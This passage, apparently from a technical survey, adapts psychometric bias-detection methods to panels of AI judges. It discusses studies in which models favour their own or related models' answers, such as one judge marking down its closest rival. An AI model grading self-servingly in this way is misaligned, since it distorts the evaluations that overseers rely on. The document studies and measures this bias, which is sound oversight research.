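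In panel B, the average is 0.72. The two fair judges are furthest from it, so the analyst removes one and then the other. The remaining judges are all biased, but they average 1.0 with only small differences between them, so the procedure keeps them as a stable set of anchors.

Purification can fail well before biased judges become a majority. Halpin (2022), in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling*, cites earlier research in which purification produced too many false alarms once about a quarter of the questions had DIF in the same direction, which corresponds to two judges in a panel of eight. Sunkavalli used purification to compare judges' severity on Portuguese and English essays, but the shifts in severity went in both directions.

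The p-values calculated after purification are also unreliable. Chen and colleagues explain in their work on DIF without known anchors that the analyst uses the same data to choose the anchors and to test the other questions, but calculates the p-values as if the anchors had been known in advance.

### Choosing the smallest total bias

Chen and colleagues propose a different rule. Of all the versions that fit the data equally well, they choose the one with the smallest total DIF, ignoring signs. For judges, this minimum-L1 rule finds the true favouritism values φ if

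Σ |φ_j| < Σ |φ_j − a_j c| for every c other than 0

where a_j is the discrimination of judge j. With equal discriminations, the smallest total comes from setting the zero at the median judge.

The analyst first picks any judge, fair or not, as a temporary anchor and fits the model. With judge 5 in panel A as the anchor, the model estimates favouritism values of −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0 and a quality gap of 1.1. The analyst then subtracts the median favouritism value, −0.8, from every favouritism value and adds it to the quality gap. This gives the correct favouritism values, 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, and the correct quality gap, 0.3.

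In panel B, the true favouritism values are 0, 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The rule makes judge 3, the median, the zero point and reports −0.6, −0.6, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The two fair judges appear hostile, and the estimated quality gap is 0.9, which overstates the author's quality by 0.6. The rule works as designed, since the total bias is 1.5 in this version and 2.1 in the true one, but its assumption is false for this panel.

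When discriminations are equal, the rule is certain to work if more than half of the judges are fair. It can also work with fewer fair judges if the others are biased in opposite directions. For example, favouritism values of −0.5, −0.4, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 have a median of zero, although only one of the five judges is fair.

Unequal discriminations make the requirement stricter, because judges with high discrimination carry more weight. If the largest discrimination is twice the smallest, more than two thirds of the judges must be fair to guarantee the right answer. Suppose the three fair judges in panel A each have a discrimination of 0.5 and the two biased ones each have 1. The fair judges' combined weight is then 1.5 and the biased judges' is 2.0, so the zero moves to judge 4 even though most of the panel is fair.

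A more literal version of the idea would choose the solution with the most judges at exactly zero. This would get panel B right, because only the two fair judges agree exactly. But real estimates are noisy, so they never agree exactly. The rule would also fail if the three biased judges all favoured the author by 0.7. Chen and colleagues also warn against letting only two questions determine the scale.

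### Confidence intervals and the lasso

Chen and colleagues compute confidence intervals for the minimum-L1 method by simulation, because sampling error in the first step carries over to the second and no simple formula describes its effect there. They draw 10,000 sets of parameters that vary around the first-step estimates by as much as sampling error would cause, repeat the second step for each set, and use the spread of the results to set the interval.

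The method was tested on simulated exams with 25 questions and 500 or 1,000 students, where 5, 10 or 14 of the questions had DIF. Its 95% intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time, roughly as often as intervals from an analysis with five known anchors. The method worked even with 14 DIF questions, more than half the exam, because eight favoured one group and six favoured the other.

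These intervals account for sampling error but not for the risk that the assumption is wrong. With more answers from panel B, the interval for judge 1's favouritism would narrow around −0.6, and the p-value would make it seem almost certain that judge 1 has a negative bias, even though it is fair.

The lasso is a related and more widely used method. It fits the model while charging a penalty for bias:

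minimize −log-likelihood + λ Σ |φ_j|

A large λ sets every judge's estimated favouritism to exactly zero, and a smaller one lets the estimates for the most biased judges differ from zero. For each of a series of λ values, Wallin and colleagues note which DIF effects are zero, hold those at zero and refit the model without the λ penalty. They then choose the λ with the best Bayesian information criterion, a score that improves with better fit and worsens with each additional parameter.

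The lasso also assumes that most judges are fair, and Chen and colleagues show that it approaches the minimum-L1 solution as λ shrinks to zero. In their simulations, it was worse than the minimum-L1 method at detecting small effects. With 500 students and small DIF in 10 of the 25 questions, the minimum-L1 method ranked a randomly chosen DIF question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen fair one 93% of the time, compared with about 80% for the lasso and 92% for an analysis with five known anchors.

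The penalty also pulls the estimates towards zero, so the lasso does not provide valid p-values by itself. *Statistical inference for the penalized EM algorithm to test differential item functioning* (2023) adds a score test that corrects for this. In simulations, this test detected more DIF than a test with two known anchors while controlling false detections.

### Treating biased judges as outliers

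Halpin treats DIF as an outlier problem. If every judge were fair, their measured advantages would differ only by sampling error, so a judge far from the others is probably biased. His robust scaling method takes a weighted average of these advantages. A judge's weight falls as its distance from the average grows, and reaches zero at 1.96 standard errors. The analyst recalculates the average and the weights until they stop changing.

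Suppose each measured advantage has a standard error of 0.15, so that a judge more than about 0.29 from the centre gets no weight. In panel A, the centre starts at the median and settles at 0.3, where judges 4 and 5 get no weight. In panel B, it starts at the median of 0.9 and settles at 1.0, where the two fair judges get no weight.

Halpin proves that the estimate stays within bounds if fewer than half of the questions have DIF, however extreme the DIF. He describes such guarantees as quite weak, because an estimate can stay within bounds and still be wrong.

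*Differential test functioning via robust scaling* (Halpin, 2024) compares the robust estimate with one that weights every question equally, to see how much DIF distorts the overall difference between groups. For panel A, the plain average is 0.58 and the robust estimate is 0.3, so the analyst would correctly conclude that the panel overstates the author's quality by 0.28. For panel B, the plain average is 0.72 and the robust estimate is 1.0, so the analyst would conclude that the panel understates the author's quality by 0.28, when the panel actually overstates it by 0.42.

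*Package {aiDIF}* (Hait, 2026) adapts robust scaling to exams that AI graders score. Groups of students take the place of authors, and human scores serve as the comparison. Its documentation describes a simulation in which the AI scores had 0.8 times the discrimination of the human scores and the groups differed in ability by half a standard deviation. A simple comparison wrongly reported scoring bias in about 16% of tests, against a target of 5%. Robust centring of the differences lowered the rate to 5%.

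Alignment is another method in this family, and psychologists often use it to compare many countries at once. It chooses the group averages that leave a few large differences between groups and many tiny ones, instead of many medium-sized ones. With its usual loss function, which grows roughly with the square root of each difference, it estimates the quality gap as 0.3 in panel A and 1.0 in panel B. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025) points out that alignment needs more questions to be free of DIF than a minimum-L1 approach does, and does not directly estimate each question's DIF.

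| Assumption or method | Estimated quality gap, panel A | Estimated quality gap, panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 is fair | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Judge 5 is fair | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Sum-to-zero rule or small-variance prior | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Purification | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Minimum L1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Robust scaling | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Alignment | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The true gap is 0.3 in both panels. Purification, minimum L1, robust scaling and alignment agree closely on panel B, but they all assume that most judges are fair, so their agreement is not independent evidence that they are right.

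### Are most judges fair to a given author?

This assumption is quite reasonable if judges favour only their own families. In a panel of eight judges, each from a different family, each author has at most one judge that favours it. Chen and colleagues show that the minimum-L1 rule allows the fair judges to differ from one author to the next. The assumption would fail for a family that supplied three of a panel's five judges.

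This assumption is much less plausible if judges from different families share tastes or blind spots. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often judges make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators.

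Errors had an average correlation of 0.391 between judges. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes with a formula from survey sampling, where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. With independent judges who had the same individual error rates, it would have been right about 94% of the time.

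Choosing judges from different families did not solve the problem. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies, and the correlation was highest between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93. Ambiguous sentences explain only part of the problem, because the effective number was still just 2.67 on sentence pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, it was 1.99.

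Kohli studied errors in general, not favouritism towards authors. But if favouritism is correlated to a similar degree, a biased majority becomes much more likely. Suppose each of nine judges has a 30% chance of favouring a particular author. If the judges are independent, the chance that five or more favour that author is about 10%, and the chance of a biased majority falls below 2% with 25 judges. With a correlation of 0.391, the chance for nine judges is about 26% under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated votes, and it would stay near 25% however many judges were added.

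### Judges that favour similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, once as multiple choice and once in free text. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key.

The multiple-choice answers showed how similar each model was to each judge. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues subtract the agreement expected by chance from models of that accuracy:

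similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracy would, and higher values mean that they make more of the same mistakes.

Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this could be due to quality, since more accurate models tend to be more similar to capable judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for each model's accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version, however, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

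A likely explanation is that a judge without an answer key accepts mistakes it would have made itself. The study found only a correlation, so it could not establish the cause. If this explanation is right, an author that makes common mistakes will get extra credit from most judges on a panel, whatever model family the author belongs to. The minimum-L1 rule would then treat the typical judge's leniency as the zero point, and a judge that caught the mistakes would appear biased against that author.

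Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable models made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different developers. If that trend has continued in newer models, it has become riskier to assume that most judges are fair to a given author.

### Small panels

Psychometricians usually apply these methods to tests with dozens of questions, but AI panels often have three to ten judges. The table shows how many biased judges a panel can contain before each rule stops protecting it, when all the bias points the same way.

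| Judges in the panel | Minimum L1, equal discriminations | Minimum L1, discriminations varying twofold | Purification, if under a quarter may be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 40 | 19 | 13 | 9 |

Misjudging a few questions rarely matters in a test of 40, but in a panel of five, one extra biased judge is enough to make panel A resemble panel B. With an even number of judges, the minimum-L1 rule may also fail to give a unique zero point. For example, if four equally discriminating judges have favouritism values of 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, every zero point between 0 and 0.6 gives the same minimum total bias.

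Halpin's theory keeps the number of questions (here, judges) fixed and lets only the number of test-takers (here, graded answers) grow. It can therefore describe sampling error in a panel of five judges, but grading more answers doesn't add judges, so there are still only five data points for deciding which judges are outliers.

Alignment has a longer history with short tests. According to *Deep Neural Networks for Detecting Statistical Model Misspecifications* (2021), the method's developers simulated it with only five questions and between 2 and 60 groups. Alignment can handle only a limited amount of DIF. As a working rule, *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), which compares public trust in scientists across countries, accepts an alignment only if fewer than 20% of the parameters differ between groups. With five judges and one author, a single biased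 judge reaches that limit. With five judges and ten authors, at most five of the 50 judge-author combinations (10%) are biased if each judge favours only its own family.

### More criteria, same judges

Having every judge score several criteria is no substitute for adding judges if a judge's favouritism affects everything it scores. Five judges scoring five criteria each produce 25 scores per answer, but if three of the judges are biased, so are 15 of the 25 scores, which is still a majority. Confidence intervals that treat the 25 scores as independent would also be too narrow.

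The minimum-L1 rule can become less reliable when judges score unequal numbers of criteria. Suppose four fair judges each give one overall score, while a fifth judge scores five criteria and favours the author by 0.8 on each. Five of the nine scores are biased, so the rule would take the fifth judge as the standard, and the other four would appear biased against the author.

Extra criteria help only if favouritism affects some of them but not others. If a judge favours its own family's style but checks facts fairly, its accuracy scores could serve as anchors for its style scores. This works only if favouring the style does not also raise the accuracy score. Such spillover is a realistic worry because the competency scores in the essay audit were overly similar.

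Rewording the prompt adds even less. When Kohli reworded the question or reversed the order of the labels, the effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. A shared prompt template can also push every judge in the same direction. Sunkavalli shows that no comparison within the panel can detect this error, and he advises against using his estimator on panels that share a template, even if they pass all its checks.

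## Comparing several judges on the same author's answers

When several judges grade the same answers by one author, differences between their grades can't come from the answers. But this design measures each judge against the others, so it treats the rest of the panel as the standard of fairness. Several studies from 2026 used this design, and their results depend heavily on how they set up the comparison.

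### Four families judging one another

*Who Judges Matters*, a September 2026 study by David Awuni, Luke Achenie and colleagues, covers four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 open-ended prompts from three public collections, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders. Four answers per prompt make six pairs, so there were 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own answers, so the study measures family preference and not self-preference.

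An answer earned 1 if the judge preferred it in both orders, 0 if it lost in both, and 0.5 if the judge's choice changed with the order. A judge's support for an author is the average of these scores over all prompts and all three opponents. Because the two scores in a comparison always add up to 1, each judge's support for the four authors adds up to 2.

The results form a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each author. The obvious test for favouritism compares scores within one row. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other three authors an average of 0.460, a difference of 16 points. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others 0.501. By this measure, the Qwen judge is badly biased and the Yi judge is fair.

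To see what is wrong with this, write judge j's support for author c as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

where b_c is the author's strength in the eyes of the whole panel and γ_jc is the judge's departure from the panel. The strengths add up to zero, and so do the departures in every row and every column. For family f, the two possible contrasts are

row: P(f, f) − average of P(f, c) over the other authors = (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff)

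column: P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other judges = (4/3) γ_ff

The row contrast includes the author's strength. In the column contrast, b_f appears in both terms and cancels.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Row contrast | Column contrast (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 (0.007 to 0.060) |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.102) |
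| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 (0.056 to 0.111) |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.103) |

Qwen and Yi have the same lift, 7.6 points. The other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly, which accounts for 8.4 of the 16 points in Qwen's row contrast. They rated Yi's answers poorly, which hid the Yi judge's extra support for them. Across the four families, the row contrast correlated at 0.95 with Bradley-Terry ability estimates, and the column contrast at −0.24. Four families are too few to say much about the column correlation, but the algebra explains the row correlation.

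The lifts average 6.7 points (interval 5.3 to 8.4), which is enough to change results. When one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel of all four judges.

### How well the result holds up

Awuni and colleagues checked whether real differences in quality could explain the lifts. Annotators with graduate training in language processing labelled 400 pairs without knowing who wrote them. The two whose labels met the study's standards agreed on 266 pairs, and the panel data were complete for 248 of these. On those 248 pairs, the effect of sharing a family was 0.370 logits without the human labels in the model and 0.382 with them.

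This evidence is reassuring but limited. The annotators' agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.48), so their labels may miss small differences in quality. The column contrast had already removed any quality that all the judges recognized equally, so the human labels could reveal only quality that judges related to the author recognize and other judges don't. The labels showed no sign of such quality.

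The order of the answers mattered more. Judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the two answers changed places, and Gemma did so in 78.8%. Random error can't produce so many reversals, because a judge that independently picks its preferred answer with probability p in each order reverses itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds one half. A judge that ignores content and picks the first answer with probability q reverses itself with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's rate would fit a judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time.

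Counting contradictory verdicts as ties stops this habit from helping any author, but it also discards any favouritism in those verdicts. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the average lift was 21.1 points. Awuni and colleagues do not treat this as a better estimate, because selecting consistent verdicts gives Qwen much more weight than Gemma. Still, it suggests that the 6.7-point figure depends partly on how often the judges contradicted themselves. If Gemma reversed itself as often on its own family's answers as on others, its support of 0.543 means it chose its own family in about 70% of its consistent verdicts.

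The main run used compressed versions of the models. A rerun with smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave an average lift of 6.6 points. Dropping the Qwen judge lowered the average to 3.7, while dropping any other judge left it between 7.1 and 9.1. All 72 variations of the analysis gave a positive average lift, ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 points. The direction of the lift is therefore much more certain than its size.

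All four model families date from 2024. The study covered only open models and English, and it left out mathematics and programming, where an answer key could have shown which answers were better. Its numbers are a poor guide to the judges people use now, but the reasoning about rows and columns does not depend on the models.

### Favouritism that the column cannot show

A bias that every judge shares can't be detected here, just as it can't be in any other set of grades. If all four judges gave Qwen ten extra points, those points would be counted in b as strength, and the column contrast would still be 0.076.

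Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, describe an equivalent limit for languages. They average each judge's scores in each language, then subtract the judge's average and the language's average and add back the overall average. The result measures how far the judge departs from the panel in that language. If every judge marked Swahili five points too low, the result would not change, so the calculation would not reveal the error.

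### When the other judges favour their own families too

Forced choices can also make a fair judge look biased. The Qwen judge can favour Qwen only by choosing it over another author. Qwen is the opponent in a third of Llama's comparisons, so this favouritism lowers the Qwen judge's average support for Llama. The Gemma and Yi judges also favour their own families, which lowers their support for Llama in the same way. The Llama judge then appears to favour Llama by comparison, even if it is fair.

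Awuni and colleagues do not adjust for this. The calculation that follows is not theirs, though it uses their published lifts. It assumes that same-family favouritism is the only way in which judges depart from one another, and that each judge gives its family the same bonus, s, against every opponent. Let B_f be the support that a fair judge would give author f. Then

own judge's support: B_f + s_f

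support from rival judge j: B_f − s_j / 3

The lift L_f is the first line minus the average of the second over the three rivals. If S is the sum of all four bonuses,

L_f = s_f + (S − s_f) / 9

Adding this up over the four families gives a total lift of (4/3)S. The reported lifts total 0.270, so S is 0.2025. Rearranging the formula gives each family's own bonus:

s_f = (9 L_f − S) / 8

| Family | Reported lift | Implied favouritism of its own judge | Part of the lift due to rival judges |
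|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.034 | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| Qwen | 0.076 | 0.060 | 0.016 |
| Gemma | 0.084 | 0.069 | 0.015 |
| Yi | 0.076 | 0.060 | 0.016 |

The average falls from 6.7 points to 5.1. Three of the judges still clearly favour their own families, but most of Llama's lift comes from the other judges favouring theirs. Even a fair Llama judge on this panel would have shown a lift of about 2.1 points, which is well inside the reported interval of 0.7 to 6.0. The study tested Llama's lift against zero, and the result would probably not have been significant if it had tested against 2.1.

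The overstatement shrinks as more model families join the panel. If K families all favour themselves equally, the column contrast is K/(K − 1) times the true favouritism, so it is too large by 50% with three families, about 33% with four, and about 14% with eight.

A smaller panel offers a partial test of whether same-family favouritism is the only interaction. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) had large Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models compare feedback on stories written by smaller models from the same families. The column contrasts were +3.8 points for Gemma, +2.6 for Llama and −2.8 for Qwen.

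Some entries off the grid's diagonal are also large. For example, the Gemma judge supported Llama 5.1 points less than the other judges did. A specific bias against Llama isn't needed to explain this, because the model above, adapted to three families, predicts −4.6 for this entry from own-family bonuses alone (+4.3 for Gemma, +2.7 for Llama and −4.5 for Qwen). The model reproduces all nine entries to within half a point, but this is a weak test because it fits three bonuses to a grid with only four independent entries.

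A large Qwen 2.5 judge favoured related models' answers to general prompts in one study but marked down their feedback on stories in the other. Favouritism measured on one task may therefore not carry over to another.

### Judges that respond less to quality

The column contrast also assumes that every judge responds equally strongly to quality. *Who Judges Matters* gives reason to doubt this, since a judge that often contradicts itself gives every author support close to 0.5. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) gives each judge its own discrimination parameter in a pairwise model, but the simple grid has no such term.

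A fair judge can therefore seem to favour its own family if the family is weak and the judge is insensitive, or if the family is strong and the judge is sensitive. The four-family panel partly fits this pattern. Qwen was the strongest author and the most consistent judge, while Gemma was a below-average author and by far the least consistent judge.

A rough calculation suggests that this explains only a small part of the result. If the judges' consistent verdicts all depend on quality in the same way, and only the share of consistent verdicts differs, the expected lifts without favouritism are about 0.4 points for Llama, 2.5 for Qwen, 1.4 for Gemma and −0.4 for Yi. The average is one point, out of 6.7. The calculation leaves out that judges may also differ in discrimination for reasons unrelated to order.

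### Ranking one fixed answer

Ansari and colleagues applied a column contrast to much newer models. Their medical study used two models from each of four families, and the judges ranked the answers without seeing who wrote them. Answer Rank Bias compares the ranks that one answer received:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the author's own judge

Rank 1 is best, so a positive value means the judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and its author ranks it second, the bias is 3 positions.

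The average was 1.22 positions (interval 1.18 to 1.26).

| Judge | Average rank of its answers, all judges | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 |

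These values are hard to compare because an answer can't rank higher than first. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, so its bias could not have been much greater than 1.0, and it was 0.97. GPT-5.6 Sol had more room to raise its own answers, which the other judges ranked at about 4.7 and Sol ranked at about 1.7. Opus may favour itself as strongly as Sol does, but this measure could not detect it.

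A judge that moves its own answer up the ranking must move others down. If the judges differ only in promoting their own answers, this makes the pooled figure 8/7 of their average favouritism. Correcting for this reduces 1.22 positions to 1.07.

The average bias was 1.26 on a sample of 100 questions judged without a scoring rubric. Showing the authors' names on 200 questions lowered the average slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15, so hiding names offers little protection. The bias was positive in all 30 medical specialties with enough data to compare, but it varied far more between judges than between specialties. In a second task, the models interviewed simulated patients, and the judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, with no clear trend as the conversations got longer.

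Do judges favour only their own answers, or their relatives' as well? The two judges from a family ranked that family's answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues note that this average includes each model judging itself, so it cannot separate the two kinds of favouritism. Combining it with the first average gives a rough answer, however. Let x be the promotion a judge gives its own answer and y the promotion it gives its sibling's, both relative to the six judges from other families. If the family figure weights the two equally, then

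(x + y) / 2 = 1.27

x − y / 7 = 1.22

The second equation holds because one of the seven "other" judges in Answer Rank Bias is the sibling. Solving the equations gives about 1.4 positions for a judge's own answers and 1.2 for its sibling's. On this estimate, most of the apparent self-preference extends to the whole family, and a panel that only stops models from judging themselves would remove about half of it.

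With the physicians' review unfinished, the study can't rule out that a model's own judge sometimes recognized merits that the others missed.

### Scores need a second subtraction

Pairwise choices and rankings make every judge hand out the same total. Scores do not, so a column contrast on scores mixes favouritism with severity. The remedy is to subtract the same difference for everyone else's answers:

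favouritism = (own judge − other judges, on the judge's own answers) − (own judge − other judges, on all other answers)

*K-Bench* (2026), a test on 178 real requests for scientific work, shows how much it matters to adjust for a judge's overall severity. GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Qwen 3.8 Max scored nine models from 0 to 10. Sol gave its own work an average of 7.90, about 0.2 below the average of the 8.01 and 8.20 it got from the other two judges. But it scored the other eight models more than a point lower than those judges did. Subtracting that difference changes Sol's result for its own work from −0.2 to +0.83. Grok's adjusted result was only +0.11.

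Sol marked its rivals down unevenly, by 0.37 to 1.82 points, with the largest deduction going to Claude Opus 5, its closest competitor. Sol gave Opus 6.40, while the other two judges gave it 8.15 and 8.29. Both of those judges ranked Opus first, but Sol ranked itself first, and that was enough to put Sol at the top of the combined table. Leaving Opus out lowers Sol's favouritism only from 0.83 to about 0.72, so most of it does not depend on that one rival. But the recalculation above assumes that the bonus is constant across opponents, which is clearly a simplification for some judges.

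Sol also favoured itself in *TraceDance* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents behave. It scored its own responses 0.16 points below its reference level and other models' responses 0.38 points below, a difference of 0.22 (interval 0.19 to 0.25). The difference for Claude Opus 4.8 was −0.01. Three studies with different tasks have now found that Sol favours its own work, which is better evidence than any one of them. Opus 4.8 stayed first and Sol stayed fifth when the GPT judge was removed, so the bias did not damage the rankings here.

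Other panels showed no own-family bias. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people in crisis, had three judges score 25 models. Llama 4 Maverick scored its own answers well above the panel's average for them, but it was lenient with every model. Once the analysis adjusted for this, its own-family residual was −0.009, compared with +0.012 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.004 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The largest residual between an unrelated judge and author was 0.058. Comparing own-family residuals with unrelated ones is sensible because a judge can score an author unusually high or low for reasons other than family.

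*GAUGE* (2026) compared two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and this gap was 0.75 points wider on a seven-point scale than the gap for other agents. *GAUGE* presents this as favouritism towards Claude, but GPT-5.5 scoring Claude agents too low could produce the same result. The two judges' rankings of the agents still had a correlation of 0.92.

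Adding human labels does not automatically fix this. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, measures how much more a judge prefers a related model than humans do, then subtracts the same figure for six control judges. On this measure, GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6. But if both figures in the subtraction come from the same comparisons, the human preference cancels out, leaving an ordinary column contrast. A bias that all the judges share could show up only in the excess over the human labels before the subtraction.

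## Measuring favouritism with an outside check on quality

A panel's grades can show that one judge favours an author more than another judge does, but not how much favouritism the judges share. To measure that, an analyst needs information about quality from outside the panel, such as human ratings, an answer key or verdicts from models the analyst has reason to trust. This information replaces the missing anchor, so the estimate of favouritism can be no more accurate than the outside information.

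### Regression on a reference score

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fit a linear regression to the judges' scores:

judge's score = severity + β × reference score + γ × own + λ × family + criterion effect + error

Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "family" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it. The coefficient β is the judge's discrimination, γ is its self-preference and λ is its family preference. The model is much like the logistic regression test for DIF, but it uses scores instead of pass/fail grades and takes the matching score from an outside reference. Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. An answer with a reference score of 0.5 then gets 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did.

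Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers. The same nine models then judged the answers on six criteria, such as completeness and faithfulness to the source. Three trained annotators also rated each answer on each criterion, and the average of their ratings served as the reference score.

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, most of all on faithfulness. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. These effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale that ends at 1. But the judges' average scores for most models fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so a shift of 0.02 could determine whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher.

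Spiliopoulou and colleagues then replaced the human ratings with ratings by other models. For each model family in turn, they removed its answers and judgments from the data and used its judges' average rating of the remaining answers as the reference. The pattern stayed much the same. The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, Llama 3 8B underrated its own, and the GPT and Claude judges showed a substantial preference for answers from their own families.

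The findings therefore don't depend on the peculiarities of one team of annotators. But a model-based reference is a weaker check, because any favouritism the judge shares with the reference family cancels out of the estimate, as it does in a panel contrast. Random errors in either reference would also distort the results in the same direction, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems.

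### What errors in the reference score do

Suppose the reference score equals true quality plus random error. Let r be its reliability within each group of authors, and let Δ be the true gap in quality between the judge's own answers and the others. Random error flattens the fitted line, so the regression finds a slope of βr instead of β. It then subtracts only βrΔ of the advantage that the judge's answers earned through quality, which was βΔ, and counts the rest as favouritism:

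estimated favouritism = γ + β(1 − r)Δ

Suppose a fair judge has β = 0.8 and its own answers really are 0.10 better. If the reliability r of the quality ratings is 0.5, the regression estimate of favouritism is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.10 = 0.04, even though the judge is fair. If its answers are 0.10 worse, the estimate is −0.04, and the judge seems too hard on itself. SIBTEST includes a correction for the same problem. Collecting more answers doesn't remove the error, but using more raters per answer reduces it, because averaging their ratings raises r.

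How serious is this for the human ratings in *Play Favorites*? The annotators' Krippendorff's alpha averaged only 0.28, partly because the answers were so uniformly good that there was little variation to agree about. (All three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time.) If alpha is roughly the reliability of one rater, the average of three raters has a reliability of

3 × 0.28 / (1 + 2 × 0.28) = 0.54

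The true reliability may be lower than 0.54, because a more experienced team rated a subset of 210 answers and its ratings correlated at just 0.33 on average with the main team's. If β is 0.8 and a judge's own answers are 0.02 better than the rest, a reliability of 0.54 would create false favouritism of 0.007, and a reliability of 0.33 would create 0.011. These amounts are between a third and a half of a typical estimate in the study.

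The calculation is rough, but its direction fits some of the findings. Two of the strongest models seemed to favour themselves, and one of the weakest seemed to do the opposite. GPT-3.5 Turbo fits less well, because it showed positive self-preference although it was already old when the study collected its data in late 2024. Using nine raters per answer instead of three would have raised the reliability to about 0.78.

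Raters can also make systematic errors. If they overrate the judge's own answers by an amount h, the estimate falls by βrh. Raters who like GPT-4o's style as much as GPT-4o does would hide its favouritism completely, while raters who dislike that style would make a fair judge look biased. Spiliopoulou and colleagues accept that a taste the judge and the raters don't share, such as a preference for long answers, can look like self-preference or hide it. Adjusting for length barely changed their results, which accounts for one such taste.

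### Subtracting gold verdicts

Chen, Wang and colleagues use a simpler calculation for pairwise comparisons. Their DBG score, named for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is

DBG = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold win rate for the same answers

The gold verdict was the majority choice of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The judges were Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The comparisons came from 500 examples in each of three datasets, which covered general instructions, translation and truthfulness.

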